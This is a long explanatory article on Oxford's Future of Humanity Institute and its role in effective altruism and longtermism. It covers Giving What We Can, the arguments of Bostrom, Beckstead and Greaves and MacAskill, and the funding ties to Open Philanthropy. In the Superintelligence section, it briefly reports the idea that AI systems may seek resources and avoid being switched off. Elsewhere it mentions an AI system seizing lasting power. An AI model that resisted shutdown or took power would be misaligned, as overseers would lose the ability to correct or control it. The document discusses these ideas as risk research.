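# How Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shaped effective altruism and longtermism

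## What was the Future of Humanity Institute, and what part did it play in founding effective altruism?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and the dangers that could cut them short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and led it until it closed on 16 April 2024. Its staff, which peaked at about 40, included philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists. Effective altruism developed in Oxford during the same years, partly through the same people, and is easily mistaken for a product of the institute.

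Effective altruism is a field of research and a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, then act on them, usually by giving money or choosing a career. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the most important one. In the final report *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), FHI researcher Anders Sandberg bases this view on neutrality about time. He reasons that if a person's wellbeing counts the same whatever century they live in, then safeguarding future people matters as much as safeguarding present ones. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends.

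Effective altruists and longtermists both rely on expected value. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A programme with a 1% chance of saving 50,000 lives has an expected value of 500 lives, which is higher than that of a programme certain to save 100, although the first will almost certainly save nobody.

### FHI's first years

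Sandberg, who warns that his history is not unbiased, finds it surprising that FHI ever started. Academic funders like a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI had none of these. The money came from James Martin, a technology writer who thought this century would make or break humanity and had endowed a new school at Oxford, the James Martin 21st Century School. FHI began as a three-year project. Martin's school gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, roughly £200,000 a year, and in its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director. It developed inside and alongside Oxford's older Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, with which it shared an office building.

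At first FHI worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement, the use of drugs and other technology to improve healthy people, partly because grants were available for it. From 2006 to 2008 the European Union paid for a project called ENHANCE, and Sandberg recalls that the staff did what the grant required while saving some time for the questions they cared about more. Catastrophic risk was one of those questions from early on. FHI held a conference on it in 2008, the same year that *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, was published.

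In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on artificial intelligence (AI) grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). By about 2010 the researchers had concluded that enhancement would matter little over the coming years compared with catastrophic risks and AI. FHI held its first AI conference in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. When Oxford's first effective altruist charity appeared in the autumn of 2009, FHI had only a handful of people and was still shifting its focus from enhancement to catastrophic risks and AI. It was years away from receiving large grants from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

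### Giving What We Can

Toby Ord, who later wrote *The Precipice* at FHI, came to Oxford from Melbourne to study ethics. As an undergraduate, he argued with friends about politics and morals, and they would try to refute him by asking why, if he believed what he said, he didn't give his money to people starving in Africa. Ord said in Philanthropy Impact's *Academic leads 'giving revolution' by pledging £1m of future earnings to charity* that the more ethics he studied, the more sensible it seemed to give the money away.

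Peter Singer had made the case in 1972 with a thought experiment, which New Books Network's *David Edmonds, "Death in a Shallow Pond"* summarises. You walk past a pond where a small child is drowning, and you can save her only by ruining your most expensive shoes. Hardly anyone thinks the shoes are a good enough reason to walk on. Singer argued that people who could easily save lives in poor countries by giving to charity, and don't, are doing something as bad. Giving What We Can, the society Ord later founded, names Singer among its inspirations.

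Sources disagree about when the charity began. University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* puts the founding in December 2009. But the student newspaper's interview with Ord, Cherwell's *Dr. Toby Ord* (2009), is dated Thursday 19 November and places the launch at Balliol College on the previous Saturday, 14 November. The charity's own list of members also shows the first joining that month. Ord's co-founders were his wife Bernadette Young, then a doctor in training, and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher. The charity started with 23 members, including Singer and the development economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster.

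Members promised at least 10% of their income until retirement. Ord told BBC News in *Toby Ord* that the figure comes from the Christian tithe. *Giving What We Can*, a case study that the University of Oxford submitted to a national assessment of its research, traces the idea of pledging to a paper on moral theory that Ord first drafted in 2006. Ord argued there that a consequentialist (someone who judges conduct by its results) should assess long-term commitments rather than single acts. It is much easier to say that a non-donor should have had a policy of giving than to identify a particular evening out they should have skipped. A fixed share also leaves donors free to spend the rest without guilt, and people are more likely to keep to such a rule than to one that requires them to give everything they can spare.

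Ord went well beyond the minimum. He earned £33,000, capped his own spending at £20,000 a year, and expected to give away about £1 million over his career. A few days after the launch, he spoke of £40 million in pledges, and 45 new people had asked to join. But growth was slower than that suggested. After a year the society had 64 members, who had pledged $21 million (about £14 million), nearly all of it from future earnings.

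By November 2026, Giving What We Can's membership page, *A powerful community of effective givers*, listed 11,476 people with a lifetime pledge and $396 million donated through lifetime and trial pledges. However, the organization's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports that staff can see the giving of only about 30% of pledgers and have some weak evidence that a large share of the others are not meeting the pledge.

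### The argument from cost-effectiveness

Ord wanted people to give more, but his more original idea was that they should give to more effective charities. He told Cherwell that the benefit of a donation is the amount multiplied by the charity's effectiveness, which varies by factors of ten. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on what to buy, would accept treatments that cost up to £30,000 for each disability-adjusted life year (DALY) they averted. Ord had found programmes abroad that averted a DALY for about £2. At that price, £1 million buys 500,000 years of healthy life, the figure he gave the newspapers.

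Ord (2013) set out the full argument in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*. The DALY adds the years a person loses by dying early to the years they live with a disability, which are weighted by severity. Someone who dies five years early, after ten years of deafness at a weight of 33.3%, has lost 5 + (10 × 0.333) = 8.33 DALYs. The unit is crude, and reasonable people could choose weights that change a result by a factor of two, but Ord argues that this hardly matters when the options differ by a factor of a hundred.

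They often do, on his figures. Among ways to fight HIV and AIDS, drug treatment came out about 50 times as cost-effective as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS, and education for high-risk groups about 1,400 times. Across 108 health programmes, $1,000 averted from 0.02 to 300 DALYs, with a median of 5. Moving money from the worst programme to the best would multiply its effect by 15,000, and from the median to the best by 60. The factor of 60 is more useful for an ordinary donor, who is unlikely to have picked the worst programme.

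All 108 estimates come from one compendium, *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*. The American charity evaluator GiveWell stopped relying on it after a 2011 check found major errors, notably in its figures for deworming. Ord did allow for error in general terms, noting that if the best programmes were really ten times worse than they look and the worst ten times better, the best would still be 150 times better than the worst.

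His most famous example fared less well. Ord compared the $40,000 it takes to train a guide dog and its owner with surgery for trachoma, an eye infection, at under $20 per patient, and concluded that the same money could cure more than 2,000 people of blindness. Singer repeated the comparison in a widely watched talk. *Fact checking comparison between trachoma surgeries and guide dogs* (2017) pointed out that the surgery prevents blindness rather than curing it, and that many patients would not have gone blind anyway. GiveWell (2009) had made the second point four years before Ord's paper, calling it "plain wrong" to count each operation as a case of blindness prevented. Singer conceded that he should have said "preventing". Young, by then a specialist in infectious diseases, defended a figure of about $100 per case, or 400 people for one dog. Singer later suggested using GiveWell's rough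 estimate for cataract surgery, about $1,000 for each severe impairment reversed, which lowers the number to 40.

Even at 40 to one, a donor who wants to help blind people has a strong reason to look at the prices first. Ord's case for comparing charities still holds after the corrections, but his specific multiples are much less reliable, and early effective altruists quoted them with more confidence than the evidence allowed.

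### What FHI gave the charity

Ord had several affiliations in 2009, and accounts of the launch name different ones. Philanthropy Impact introduced him as an FHI researcher, while BBC News called Balliol his employer. Both descriptions are fair, since his main academic post was a junior research fellowship at Balliol and he also held positions at the Uehiro Centre and FHI, according to Brain Preservation Foundation's *Toby Ord*. He had been a research associate at the latter two since 2006. LittleSis' *Toby Ord* dates his time at FHI from 2014, probably referring to his later, more senior post there.

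According to the University of Oxford case study, the Uehiro Centre, Balliol and FHI provided practical help, including administrative support and hosting events, some for the public or the press. The study does not separate their contributions and mentions no funding from FHI. Volunteers ran the society until the summer of 2012.

The charity's focus on poverty did not come from FHI either. On the day of the launch, Cherwell's *Oxford academic promises £1m to charity* reported that members promised their money to whichever organisations could "most effectively use it to fight poverty in the developing world". Ord planned to make his own first donations to groups working on parasitic worms, tuberculosis and malnutrition. The charity did not address human extinction at first, and it widened its scope to animal welfare and the long-term future only after 2014.

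FHI has a stronger claim to Ord's later work. When he published the cost-effectiveness paper in March 2013, he was a fellow of the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, through which FHI had secured a second round of funding from James Martin. Sandberg describes the paper in his account of FHI's research, while the university credits it to the philosophy faculty in its case study. But Ord was already making the same argument to journalists in 2009. On the evidence, FHI was one of three hosts for the founding itself. It gave Ord an affiliation, colleagues and some administrative help, and he built something that was not on its research agenda.

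### 80,000 Hours, CEA and the name

Within two years the Oxford group had moved on from donations to careers. Students there started an advice service called High Impact Careers in early 2011. It was renamed 80,000 Hours, which is roughly the number of hours in a working life. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism* dates its formal founding to October 2011. Both groups wanted to pay staff, so they needed a registered charity as a parent organization, and they had to choose a name for it.

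People in the movement also had no good word for themselves. The usual term, "super-hardcore do-gooder", was a joke. MacAskill's *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* lists some of the names considered for the new body, including the Alliance for Rational Compassion, the Optimal Altruism Network and the Evidence-based Philanthropy Association. On 5 December 2011 the group voted, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) won by a clear margin. Ord and Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later wrote policy reports with FHI, both took part, but they were choosing a name for the two charities and FHI had no stake in it. MacAskill had pushed for "effective altruism" but expected CEA to be a legal shell that the public would never hear of. The phrase spread anyway. Jeff Kaufman, an early blogger on the subject, still leaned towards "smart giving" in 2012, but in February 2013 he added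 a note to *A Name for a Movement?* saying that the community had settled on "effective altruism".

The phrase "effective altruism" predated the Oxford vote. In January 2003, a contributor to the wiki of SL4, an online group that discussed the future of AI, used it as the title of a page arguing that work on the "Singularity", the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, did more good than giving to an AIDS foundation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used "effective altruist" in 2007. Nobody has shown that the Oxford voters had either use in mind.

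### Roots outside the institute

Singer's argument is more than thirty years older than FHI. GiveWell, in the United States, was already scrutinizing the evidence on trachoma surgery in January 2009, ten months before Ord launched Giving What We Can, which came to rely on GiveWell's recommendations. Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2026), an interview with the philosopher David Edmonds about his history of the drowning-child argument, also traces effective altruism to the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit.

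Effective altruism also has roots in the rationalist blogs, where people interested in probability and AI discussed how to reason better. In November 2006, FHI helped start one of these, *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog on rationality and the future that later became the personal blog of the economist Robin Hanson, an FHI research associate. Sandberg calls it the seed of *LessWrong*, the forum that became the rationalists' main meeting place. Some of the people who built CEA were *LessWrong* readers, though it is hard to say how many came to effective altruism that way.

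## What did Bostrom and Beckstead argue about the far future, and do the arguments hold?

In 2003, two years before he founded FHI, Bostrom tried to calculate what humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He reasoned that an advanced civilisation could use the starlight now going unused to support people with lives worth living. He called this loss astronomical waste. Nick Beckstead built a more careful case in his doctoral thesis ten years later, and the two supplied much of the reasoning that longtermists now rely on.

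### Astronomical waste

Bostrom began with our local supercluster of galaxies, which contains roughly 10¹³ stars. He estimated that a technologically advanced civilisation could build computers around each star that performed 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. If software can be conscious, then 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds could exist at once, and a century's delay loses about 10³⁸ lives. Since a century has about three billion seconds, each second of delay loses around 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

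Bostrom also gives a smaller estimate for readers who doubt that software can be conscious. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion (10¹³) potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though, by this reasoning, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than any charity in the world. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing we do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. If their resources stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1% of them, while an existential catastrophe wastes them all. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about 10 million years, and more if the resources last longer.

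The contentious numbers about stars and brains cancel out, so numerically the comparison depends only on the ratio between two lengths of time. It also assumes, as moral premises, that a good life adds about as much value however many others there are, and that it does not count for much less because it comes later. Bostrom pointed out that one need not be a utilitarian to accept these premises, and that it is enough if they hold for some significant part of what is good.

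Bostrom conceded more to person-affecting views, on which the interests of people whose existence depends on our choice count for less or not at all. On these views, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He put that loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, so existential risk would be very important but not the only priority. He added that some people alive at the time might live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, and thought it unwise to put the chance below 1%. How soon that happens would then matter too, because anyone who died of old age first would miss it. Someone with a person-affecting view therefore has to weigh safety against speed, while a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of wellbeing, should always choose safety.

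### Maxipok

A decade later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) added two adjectives to the definition of existential risk. Extinction now had to be *premature*, and the lost potential had to be for *desirable* development. Under the first condition, a civilisation that flourishes until the universe can no longer support it has not suffered an existential catastrophe. Under the second, a civilisation that grows rich and powerful may have suffered one if its machines have replaced people and feel nothing.

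Bostrom sorts the catastrophes into four classes by whether humanity reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature.

| Class | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching maturity |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover |
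| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have, and cannot put this right |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good |

He also showed that the argument doesn't depend on space travel. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length lie ahead. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. Derek Parfit had made the underlying point in 1984, when he argued that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is much smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone.

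Bostrom concludes from this that we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule maxipok and presents it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, acknowledging that there are other moral ends. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Because extinction is always possible, following maximin would mean acting as if it were coming and enjoying ourselves now.

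Bostrom also gives reasons that do not depend on adding up lives. We may owe something to the generations that handed civilisation down to us. And since we may be badly confused about what is valuable, it makes sense to keep humanity going until somebody understands it better. These reasons support taking existential risk seriously, but they fall far short of making it more important than everything else. His case for that still depends on the enormous number of possible future lives.

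### Beckstead's four assumptions

In his thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) looked for premises that people who reject utilitarianism could accept. He completed it at Rutgers University in May 2013, shortly before joining FHI. MacAskill read every chapter, and Bostrom, FHI's director, gave extensive comments at an early stage, so Bostrom had some influence on the thesis even though FHI did not produce it.

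Beckstead concludes that, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is how our descendants develop over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. He says he does not have great confidence in this, but he thinks it could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it too little credence.

His method is to divide history into long periods, such as centuries, judge how well each one goes, and add up the results. This rests on four assumptions:

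- Period Independence: how much a good period adds to history as a whole does not depend on what happens in other periods.
- Additionality: a period in which people live good lives is better than a period in which nothing of value happens.
- Temporal Impartiality: the value of a period does not depend on when it occurs.
- Risk Neutrality: an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

Beckstead supports Temporal Impartiality with an example from Parfit, in which someone leaves broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it. If we discounted harm by 5% a year, an injury ten years from now would be over a hundred times worse than the same injury a century later, which is hard to believe.

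Period Independence is more contentious, and Beckstead defends it with a story. World leaders decide to build a defence against asteroids, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people from an inaccessible part of the universe planted life on Earth, and that these people were very numerous and had wonderful lives. If good periods counted for less once there had been plenty of them, the leaders would now have a reason to care less about the asteroids, which seems absurd.

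Beckstead gives civilisation at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. If it does, he gives it at least a 1% chance of settling other stars and lasting 100 trillion years, until the last of them burn out. So the expected length of the future is at least 1% × 1% × 100 trillion = 10 billion years. (One passage misprints the 100 trillion as 10 trillion, but the 10 billion is correct.) Reducing existential risk by one in a million therefore adds 10,000 expected years. Making the present century go twice as well would be worth only 100 years like ours, a hundredth as much.

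Beckstead admits that any particular probability here is arbitrary, but argues that going below 1% would take more certainty about the future than anyone can have. The result depends heavily on the second 1%, however. If we never settle the stars, a 1% chance of a billion years gives an expected future of 10 million years, and a one-in-a-million reduction in risk adds only ten years. Doubling the value of this century would then be better, unless we could reduce the risk by more than one in 100,000. That may well be possible, given governments' past work on tracking asteroids and monitoring diseases, so there is still a case for caring about extinction without space settlement, though no longer an overwhelming one.

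### Why Beckstead preferred trajectory changes

Beckstead accepts most of Bostrom's reasoning but thinks maxipok does not follow from it. A trajectory change is any lasting change in how the future unfolds, and avoiding extinction is only the most extreme kind. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have, so he only sped up progress. The men who wrote the United States Constitution, by contrast, could easily have written a different one, and their choices still constrain American politics. A change in values or institutions that made the whole future a thousandth better would not prevent a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because a loss that small is not drastic. The change could still be enormously valuable, and it might be much easier to bring about.

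Beckstead is right about the logic, but nobody knows which small changes will last, and his own suggestions (better education, better political systems, more humane values) are things people favour anyway. Existential risk is easier to work on because people can list the threats and look for ways to reduce them. Beckstead grants this, calls reducing existential risk potentially the most attractive way to shape the future, and devotes much of the thesis to it.

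Beckstead also complicates Bostrom's choice between speed and safety, since faster progress can affect risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance of war between nuclear powers this century, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear one, and a 1% chance that this kills everybody. If getting through the dangerous period a year sooner lowers the chance of war by a hundredth, it cuts existential risk by 10⁻⁸, which is worth 100 expected years. But he acknowledges that someone else's estimate, equally good, might show faster progress losing 100 years.

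### Lives in rich and poor countries

Ordinary good deeds also have lasting indirect effects, which Beckstead calls ripple effects. These led him to the most disputed remark in the thesis. Because richer countries produce more innovation and their workers are more productive, it seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal.

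He uses "important" to refer only to good or bad consequences for the world in general, and sets aside questions of justice and of what people owe one another. He gives the remark as an example of what might follow if his argument is right, and says nobody knows how far ripple effects extend or whether they are good. He writes that the two lives are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards.

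Critics of longtermism object that this reasoning favours people who are already well off. The qualifications do not fully answer them, because a theory that ranks the saving of lives by economic output is troubling even if it postpones questions of justice. The remark is also weak on Beckstead's own terms, because it assumes that more innovation makes the far future better, yet he cannot say whether faster progress raises or lowers existential risk. It also doesn't imply that donors should give in rich countries, because "other things being equal" sets aside differences in cost. Saving a life costs so much less in poor countries that the ripple effects of saving one in a rich country would have to be many times larger to compensate.

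### Do people who may never exist count?

Additionality fails if creating happy people is not good in itself, and person-affecting views are most damaging here. The usual argument for these views is that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. A child who is never born is not there to be worse off, so creating a happy child benefits nobody.

Beckstead replies that the same reasoning would show that creating a child whose short life contains only pain is not bad. People usually amend the view to count the interests of possible people whose lives would be miserable and ignore those whose lives would be good. Strangely, the amended view implies that if nearly everyone in the future would have an excellent life and a few would suffer terribly, it would be better for humanity to die out, because only the few would count. It also implies that the end of humanity would be an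 improvement if everybody alive agreed to have no children and became slightly happier as a result.

A more moderate view gives possible people some weight, but less than it gives other people. Beckstead is right that the far future would still be very important even at a weight of 1%. But his 10,000 years would then count as only 100, exactly what we would gain by making this century go twice as well, so the far future would be comparable in importance to the present, not vastly more important.

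Beckstead's own view also faces a difficult case. A philanthropist can either restore sight to ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. If possible people count fully, paying the couples seems to do more good, because each child gains a whole life, including sight. Beckstead accepts that this is hard to believe, but finds the rival views worse across the whole range of cases.

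The method is fair, but Beckstead relies on intuitions about human extinction to decide between theories, even though he argues in an earlier chapter that moral intuitions are unreliable, especially about the far future. He acknowledged part of the problem that July in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, saying that he had dwelt on the ways intuition fails and neglected the ways theory fails when people use it to correct intuition. He also said that someone who mostly accepts the thesis might still be wise not to put too much effort into a single kind of concern.

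### Fanaticism

Risk Neutrality leads to a problem that Beckstead could not solve. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket with a 99.99% chance of another year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years, with the chance multiplied by 0.9999. You accept, and he offers you a hundred years on the same terms, then a thousand. Each swap looks worth taking, but after 10,000 of them your chance is about 37%, and after 100,000 it is roughly one in 20,000, so you will almost certainly die when you could have had a nearly certain year of happy life. The thesis gives the one-in-20,000 figure for 10,000 swaps, but this slip does not affect the argument.

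There are three ways out, and all are bad. You can be timid and refuse at least one swap, even though it multiplies the prize for a tiny extra risk. You can be reckless and accept every swap. Or you can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Timid people need an upper limit on how good things can get. If 10 trillion happy years comes close to that limit, they would turn down a coin toss between 10⁸⁰ happy years and two hours of misery, but accept one between 10 trillion happy years and one hour of misery. Reckless people end up as fanatics, who will always give up a sure finite good for a tiny chance of some much larger finite one. An infinite good is better still, so they must prefer any chance of it, however small, to any finite good.

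Period Independence sets no upper limit on value, and together with Risk Neutrality it puts Beckstead on the reckless side. He acknowledges the result as a paradox and recommends that we keep using our inconsistent principles, with taste, until someone finds better ones. But he never shows why we should trust expected value for the far future when it leads to absurd results elsewhere.

### Strong longtermism

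The philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill took up both men's arguments in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They credit Bostrom with the argument from total utilitarianism and Beckstead with one from somewhat broader assumptions, and set out to make the case more rigorous and broader still. They argue that in the most important decisions we face today, the best options are those that are best for the far future, and that most of those options' benefit comes more than about a century from now.

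Greaves and MacAskill's main addition is a cost-effectiveness comparison of the kind Ord had used for health programmes. Malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with three ways of reducing risk, using three estimates of the expected number of future people. The lowest estimate, 10¹⁴, excludes space settlement and conscious software.

| Lives saved, or equivalent, per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
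| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the lowest estimate, asteroid detection is much less cost-effective than bednets, and pandemic preparedness is slightly less so. Only work on AI is still more cost-effective than bednets, and its figures are the least certain. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of this work. If both numbers were 0.001%, bednets would be more cost-effective than AI work too. They consider it unreasonable to set both numbers that low but accept that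 others may disagree.

Greaves and MacAskill also use AI to give a better answer to person-affecting views. They describe futures in which an AI system, or a dictator who controls one, takes power and keeps it for as long as civilisation lasts. Many people might live in such a future, so preventing it would improve lives instead of adding them. This is Beckstead's trajectory change applied to a specific danger, and it matters even to many people who see no loss in extinction itself. The argument does not persuade those who think two futures containing different people cannot be compared at all, a position Greaves and MacAskill reject as implausible.

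Greaves and MacAskill make less progress on fanaticism. They point out that people wear cycle helmets to avoid risks of about one in a million, and by their estimate $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000. A government that spent the money would hardly be fanatical. But a donor who gave $10,000 would lower the chance by only one in ten billion, and people base few everyday decisions on odds that small. Greaves and MacAskill still tentatively favor following expected value, but they list fanaticism among the weakest points in their case, along with the cost-effectiveness figures and our ignorance of our actions' long-run effects.

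## How did FHI's ideas reach effective altruist organisations, funders and the public?

Arguments about galaxies and trillions of years reached donors largely through people who had worked at both FHI and the effective altruist charities. Beckstead is the clearest example. As a graduate student, he co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We Can and pledged half his after-tax income to fighting poverty, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. By the time Muehlhauser interviewed him in July 2013, he had been Giving What We Can's director of research and a summer analyst at GiveWell, sat on CEA's board of trustees, and had just become a research fellow at FHI. Because he had joined the movement before the institute, he could bring ideas from each to the other.

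According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, Beckstead left FHI in November 2014. He went to Open Philanthropy, where he oversaw much of the grantmaking on global catastrophic risks. In November 2021 he became chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He ran its Future Fund, which backed projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and chose projects on much the same reasoning as in the thesis he had finished eight years earlier. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Beckstead and the rest of his team resigned. A jury later convicted the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

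At least four other people went from FHI to Open Philanthropy, some of them with a job in between. Daniel Dewey, hired by FHI in 2012 to work on AI safety, introduced himself in a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, as Open Philanthropy's program officer in charge of that subject. Joseph Carlsmith, a former FHI research assistant, joined in September 2018 to study risks to humanity's long-term future (Levine 2019, *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*). Andrew Snyder-Beattie, FHI's director of research, joined in April 2019 as a program officer for biosecurity, according to Open Philanthropy. He now leads the biosecurity program at Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and directs more than $200 million in grants (Coefficient Giving, *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*). Max Daniel, another former FHI employee, joined in November 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Max Daniel*).

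Former FHI staff have therefore run a large funder's grantmaking on both AI and biosecurity. This is good evidence of contact between FHI and the funder, but weaker evidence that FHI changed anyone's mind, because Beckstead had written his thesis before he arrived at FHI, and people who already worried about extinction had few other places to work.

Sandberg writes that effective altruism in turn influenced FHI, pushing it towards research topics where its work would make the greatest difference compared with what would have happened anyway. In June 2016 FHI recruited MacAskill and Greaves to start a programme on the philosophical foundations of effective altruism, run jointly with CEA. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which later published MacAskill and Greaves's paper on strong longtermism, opened in January 2018. It had £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of £2 million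 more from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*.

### The Global Priorities Project

CEA and FHI worked together most directly on the Global Priorities Project, which began as a pilot inside CEA in January 2014 and later became a joint venture. It tried to work out which problems governments and donors should tackle first. Its lead researcher was Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who was running a training programme at FHI by 2018.

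Owen Cotton-Barratt estimated that the Global Priorities Project had the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff, and FHI employees did some of its work (Grace, 2014, *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project*). One of his papers dealt with research of unknown difficulty. For example, a government deciding how much to spend on nuclear fusion has some idea of how valuable success would be but almost none of how hard it is to achieve. Its choice of budget implies a guess about the odds of success, and Cotton-Barratt thought the government would guess better if it did so explicitly.

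The project also had a draft report on unprecedented technological risks, and one person in policy asked for a stack of printed copies to hand out at the office. The report came out that September, with Bostrom, Beckstead, Ord and MacAskill among its seven authors. In February 2016 the project brought together twenty academics and policymakers from five countries to discuss existential risk. A report on diplomacy and existential risk followed in 2017, after a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry.

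FHI also worked closely with CEA and shared an office with it, according to FHI's profile on the non-profit jobs site Idealist, *The Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford*. Because the same few people wrote the reports, sat on the boards and used the same rooms, it is often impossible to say which organisation an idea came from.

### From poverty to the long-term future

The Oxford charities started with global poverty, and both CEA and 80,000 Hours later put existential risk above it. The change is hard to date exactly. In March 2014 Cotton-Barratt told Grace that people interested in setting priorities tended to think long-run effects mattered most, but that focusing on them too strongly would "cause others to write us off". So at least some people around CEA held this view before they were ready to emphasise it publicly. By 2017 80,000 Hours was openly arguing that reducing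 extinction risk should be among humanity's highest priorities.

CEA presented its version of the argument in *The Long-Term Future*, an undated profile on the introductory website it ran for the movement. It argues that work on the far future has a higher expected value than anything aimed at nearer benefits. The profile dates from 2014 or later, because it mentions the Open Philanthropy Project, a name first used that year.

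The profile's reasoning is mostly Beckstead's. It cites his thesis and repeats his estimate of 10 billion expected years. That estimate depends on the claim that settling other stars is possible, which the profile supports with a review of expert opinion that Beckstead published through FHI. It takes from Bostrom the definition of existential risk and the remark that people who have studied the question typically put the total risk this century at 10–20%.

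One argument in the profile, from 80,000 Hours, is that most people would rather prevent a hundred people from suffering a century from now than one person from suffering just as much next year, which suggests that they care about future generations. But the example assumes that the hundred people will exist. Someone can choose to spare them and still think nothing would be lost if they were never born, so the example does little to show that preventing extinction is worth more than fighting poverty. That claim depends on Beckstead's arguments against person-affecting views, and the profile only summarises the debate about them.

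CEA listed reasons to disagree, including doubts about expected value and about whether anyone can affect the far future. It also acknowledged that its numbers might be far too high. In that case, a tiny cut in extinction risk would be only about as good as the greatest victories imaginable today, which would still be a reason to take the work seriously but no longer a reason to rank it first.

### Superintelligence and Open Philanthropy's money

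*Superintelligence* (2014), which began as Bostrom's chapter on AI, reached far more people than any of the papers. FHI had circulated an early manuscript at its AI conference in January 2011, and a study group there discussed the drafts. AI safety researchers had talked about two of the book's central ideas before FHI set them out formally. The first is that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal. The second is that systems with very different goals have similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, so a system could be dangerous without any ill will. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, and FHI's income rose substantially afterwards. In 2015 FHI's researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI and other large risks, and the European Research Council awarded a further €2 million.

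FHI had developed most of the ideas that mattered to longtermists before the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, paid for any of them. By Sandberg's figures, 60% of FHI's money between 2005 and 2016 came from James Martin's school, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. Open Philanthropy's first grant to FHI, of about $116,000 in September 2016, was for hiring a biosecurity researcher.

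The first large grant, of £1,620,452, came in March 2017. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) sets out the case for it. FHI was spending about £1 million a year, mostly from academic grants that arrived at irregular intervals, and it had only £327,000 in unrestricted reserves. It planned to add £1 million to the reserves, so that it could offer jobs without waiting to hear about the next grant, and to spend the rest on junior staff.

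Beckstead investigated the grant. He judged *Superintelligence* to be FHI's most significant output so far and the best strategic analysis of AI risk anyone had written, and he liked that the researchers shared effective altruist values. Open Philanthropy named him in its write-up but did not mention that he had worked at FHI until 2014. His familiarity with FHI was presumably useful, but donors reading the assessment would have wanted to know that he had worked there.

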